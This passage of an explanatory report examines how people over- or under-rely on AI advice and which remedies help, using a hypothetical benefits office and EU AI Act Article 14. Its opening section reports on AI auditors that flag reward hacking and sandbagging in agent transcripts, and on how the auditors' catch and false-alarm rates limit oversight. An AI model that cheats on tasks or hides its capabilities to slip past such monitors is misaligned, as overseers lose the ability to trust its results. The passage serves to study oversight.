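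METR expects that the analysis contains other errors that nobody has caught. It believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's mistakes, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

AI auditors can reduce how much people have to read by flagging suspicious transcripts. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several models on transcripts that people had already labelled. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score) and about 80% of cases of sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Catching more cases meant wrongly flagging more innocent transcripts.

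False alarms are a bigger burden here than with hospital alerts because each alert may take hours to check. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts involved sandbagging, an auditor with these rates would flag 80 of the 100 transcripts with sandbagging and 495 of the 9,900 without it. Reviewers would have 575 transcripts to read instead of 10,000, but only about one in seven would contain sandbagging, and they would never see the 20 cases the auditor missed. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is essential.

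They consider AI auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, which doesn't require anyone to know which flags are right. If $f$ is the share of transcripts flagged and $p$ is the true share with sandbagging, then

$$f = 0.8p + 0.05(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{f - 0.05}{0.75}$$

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates that 1% contain misbehaviour. But when misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the auditor flagged 6% of innocent transcripts while the formula still assumed 5%, it would flag 6.74% overall and the formula would give 2.3%, more than double the true rate. People would still have to read a random sample of ordinary transcripts closely enough to measure the false-alarm rate, and measure it again whenever the agents or the auditor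 changed.

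## What helps people rely on AI appropriately?

A remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones, or it may take more time than it saves. The benefits office would therefore want to know how a remedy changes both over-reliance and under-reliance, and how much effort it adds. Few experimenters have measured all three.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules that make doctors consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis as examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to improve meals shown in photographs by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate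 one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The three forcing designs made them do one of the following:

- click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion;
- choose a swap themselves, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer;
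- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so it combines them.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

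Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. On the full decision, which included choosing the replacement, people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

Forcing didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, and the table suggests why. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals,

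$$\text{overall accuracy} = 0.75 \times \text{accuracy when AI is right} + 0.25 \times \text{accuracy when AI is wrong}$$

This gives an accuracy of about 72% without forcing and 67% with it on the meals where the AI was right. Forcing therefore seems to have increased under-reliance by about 5 points, and Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe it as reducing reliance on correct suggestions. The 5-point loss applied to three quarters of the meals and the 19-point gain to the other quarter, so the two nearly cancelled out. If people behaved the same way with other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would reduce accuracy by nearly 4 points. These rough estimates suggest that an office with an accurate system should use forcing only for the claims on which the system is weakest.

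The added effort depends on the task. Choosing an ingredient first takes a few seconds, but a benefits officer who had to decide before seeing the AI's summary would need to read the 180 pages. The office could save time by showing the summary and hiding only the recommendation, but the officer would then form a first opinion from a summary that left out the physiotherapist's letter.

People disliked the forcing designs less than later descriptions suggest. They rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. However, according to the abstract, the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the least favourable ratings.

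Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This limits the value of forcing, because these people may need the least help. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that most people prefer to avoid mental effort.

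Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. The designs were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition.

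### Experiencing failures and having to justify decisions

People may check an AI more carefully if they have seen it fail. In the 2008 experiment mentioned earlier, which Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey ran with 24 people, participants checked the automation more carefully if their practice had included failures. But even those who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training didn't check everything they needed to.

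*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites later studies in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail early. It adds that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use the AI. The programmers in an earlier section seemed to stay careful after a visible failure only until the agent next got something right, so one training session may not be enough. An office could mix a few practice claims containing planted mistakes into ordinary work, much as airports insert fictitious weapons into baggage scans. If planted mistakes were much more common than real ones, though, officers might start rejecting sound recommendations.

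Giving people feedback on their ordinary decisions would take less work, and such feedback helped people resist a consistently wrong chatbot. But the benefits office often doesn't find out which of its refusals were wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in 2000 by telling students in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, didn't have this benefit. In a related study of professional pilots, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more.

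The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to justify. An office that mainly counts completed claims makes its officers accountable for speed. An office that asks for a written reason only when an officer overrides the AI makes agreeing easier, which could increase over-reliance. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all decisions would avoid that problem, though it would take time. Accountability can also make people rely more on irrelevant details, as it did in the experiments on the dilution effect.

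### Warnings before a task

People can read a warning in seconds before they start a task. Vicente and Matute tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted images of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a fictional disease. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and mislabelled all ten in which one colour had a 60-to-40 majority, so it was wrong 17% of the time. Participants then sorted 25 more samples without AI.

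The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with AI | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
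| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

The warning barely helped in the third experiment while the AI was giving advice, although its effect in the second looks impressive. People who had never used the AI made far fewer mistakes, so the task was easy and the AI's advice caused most of the errors.

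Vicente and Matute conclude that warnings at least make people less likely to copy an AI's mistakes later, when they work alone. Their evidence is that unwarned people in the third experiment did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI, while warned people didn't. But the difference between warned and unwarned people (15% compared with 24%) wasn't statistically significant. They also recommend emphasising an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be chance, so that advice is stronger than the evidence.

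In the third experiment, people followed many of the AI's mistakes even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. Among those who used the AI, 85% of the warned people and 81% of the unwarned people said they had noticed mistakes. On average, they estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the real figure.

The warnings didn't noticeably increase under-reliance. When the AI labelled samples correctly in the first experiment, people were about as accurate with a warning as without one. But most of those samples were very easy, so people could see for themselves that the AI was right.

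### An AI that sometimes stays silent

All of these remedies require people to pay more attention to the AI's advice. Another approach is to give them less advice. With AI abstention, the system is designed to withhold advice in some cases, usually because its answer would be unreliable or of little use.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react when an AI abstains. They analysed the choices of 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each question had two good options and several clearly worse ones. People chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

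One group received advice on all eight questions. For the other group, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two questions in the middle. The researchers told participants that the AI gave advice when its input would help, but had actually chosen the two questions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

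| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought themselves expert | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The "experts" were the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest. Abstention affected them differently from everyone else, and that difference was statistically significant, but the fall among everyone else could be due to chance. The pattern disappeared when the researchers instead sorted people by how often their first answers were right, so confidence seems to matter more than skill.

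Abstention may have kept confident people from losing interest in the advice. On questions they first got wrong, those who always received advice accepted 57% of it early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstention works by reducing the mental burden of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with one's own. Self-rated experts did report less burden with abstention (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6 without it), while the others reported 2.8 either way. But using their model, the researchers attribute only about 2.3 percentage points of the experts' 15-point increase to reduced burden. They also estimate that abstention has almost no remaining effect, but the model assumes that this effect is the same for everyone. Because the experts' gain and the others' loss nearly cancel out across the whole sample,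 an estimate close to zero is unsurprising and doesn't show that reduced burden explains the experts' increase.

Confident people in the comparison group may also have grown impatient because some of the advice was pointless, rather than because it was frequent. On two questions that had two good options, the AI told people to choose one even if they had already picked the other. The researchers found no link between how often the AI had disagreed with people and how often they later accepted its advice, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

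Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment can show a reduction in under-reliance but can't measure over-reliance. If the AI had made mistakes, the confident people might have accepted more of them too. A real system could offset this by abstaining where it is most likely to be wrong, if it can identify those cases. The benefits office would also have to consider that staff who lack confidence might lose advice they need. An average across all officers could hide both effects.

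### Saying where to look

An AI can also point out an important decision without recommending what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared giving recommendations with only pointing out decisions in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical. They also played games without help.

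Players made better moves when they were given a recommended move, or only told to pay attention, than when they had no help. The recommended move helped most at the critical moment, but players who received it played worse on the following moves, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide. Players who had only been told to pay attention played better on the following moves too.

Poulidis and colleagues believe that the recommendation interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The recommended move may also have led to positions that the players wouldn't have chosen and didn't understand, making the next moves harder even if they tried just as hard. Either way, a person who accepts one step from an AI may be less prepared for the next. A benefits officer who accepts an AI's recommendation to refuse a claim without working through the evidence could similarly struggle to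 explain the decision when the claimant calls.

Stronger players benefited more from being told to pay attention, which gave them over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move. Weaker players often needed the move itself. A signal to look at page 131 could therefore be enough for an experienced officer, but a new one might read the letter without seeing why it mattered.

Attention signals take more effort than recommendations, so they suit decisions where people have time to think. They also depend on the AI identifying the critical moments correctly. Chess programs are extremely good at this, but a benefits system that overlooks page 131 won't flag it for anyone. The experiment therefore supports using attention signals from a reliable AI, but it doesn't show how people would cope with missing or false ones.

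### Choosing which cases people should see

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers a method for deciding which cases an AI should settle alone, which should go to people, and what those people should see. The researchers tested it on fact-checking, using Wikipedia-based statements whose truth they could look up. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were true.

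Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when $x$ is above one half and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person gets the statement right after seeing $x$. If people see the AI's exact probability, the best accuracy available on that statement is

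$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}$$

The AI should therefore decide alone when $x$ or $1-x$ is larger than $V(x)$. Otherwise, a person should decide. To estimate $V(x)$, the researchers showed 1,501 people the AI's probabilities and asked each to judge 30 statements. People could look things up online and earned more for accurate answers.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides |
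|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved the result when the AI was unsure but made it slightly worse when the AI was confident. The calculated rule was to give people the statements with AI probabilities between 33% and 69% and to automate the rest.

The shape of the curve also shows how much to tell people about the AI's predictions. Suppose that half of the statements have a 24% probability of being true and the other half have an 81% probability. If people see these figures, they get an average of 76% right. According to the curve, they get about 63% right if they see only the average probability, 52.5%. When blending probabilities always reduces accuracy in this way, the curve is convex and people should see the AI's exact figure. The curve might have had a different shape if confident predictions had made people stop trying. People did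 spend about 40% less time on statements that the AI was certain were true than on those it rated 50% likely, but this wasn't enough to make hiding the figures worthwhile.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on which other cases the AI has settled. To test this, the researchers predicted how well five policies would work and then tried them on 2,000 new people. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

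| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
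| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation was slightly more accurate than having the AI decide every case, which would have been right 73.3% of the time. It also saved people more than half the time they would have spent deciding every case themselves. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases made no clear difference to accuracy, but it clearly helped when they had to decide every case. There, showing the probability as one of three levels worked about as well as giving the exact figure.

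The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI, probably because statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people.

The main problem in this experiment was that people gave too little weight to the AI, mostly because they overestimated how good their own information was. 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would add only 0.1. A warning that made these people more sceptical of the AI would probably have made them less accurate.

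The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the web. On its own, it got 86.4% of the statements right. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers assumed people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old ones. The model's true accuracy may be higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes the researchers checked involved wrong or ambiguous labels.

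Before using the rule, the benefits office would need to estimate its own curve from calibrated probabilities and many past claims with known correct decisions. The fact-checking calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a wrong refusal may do much more harm than a wrong approval. The method allows other goals, so the office could give wrong refusals more weight and send more refusals to officers.

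Automation also removes the chance to catch a confident mistake before the claim is decided. If the system overlooks page 131 and is therefore 95% sure that the man can walk 200 metres, the rule will settle his claim without an officer. Automation can still be more accurate overall if officers would introduce more errors than they would correct. To find out, the office would need to keep checking a random sample of automated claims. It may also be legally unable to automate refusals, because European data protection law limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

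### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the invented benefits system would be covered.

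These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Critics doubt that awareness will achieve much. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act doesn't adequately address automation bias when people and AI make decisions together. Vicente and Matute add that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. In their third experiment, most people noticed the AI's mistakes and estimated its error rate well, but followed it anyway. Similarly, the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed in a questionnaire afterwards that they knew the correct rule.

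Defenders of Article 14 can reply that awareness is only one of its requirements. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An aware officer with the time and power to reopen a claim is in a better position than the participants in a short online experiment.

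That answers the claim that the Act relies on awareness alone, but not the concern about results, because an officer can have every ability on the list and still approve a wrong refusal. The office could test its oversight by planting known mistakes and recording how many its officers catch, how many sound recommendations they reject and how long they take. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test.
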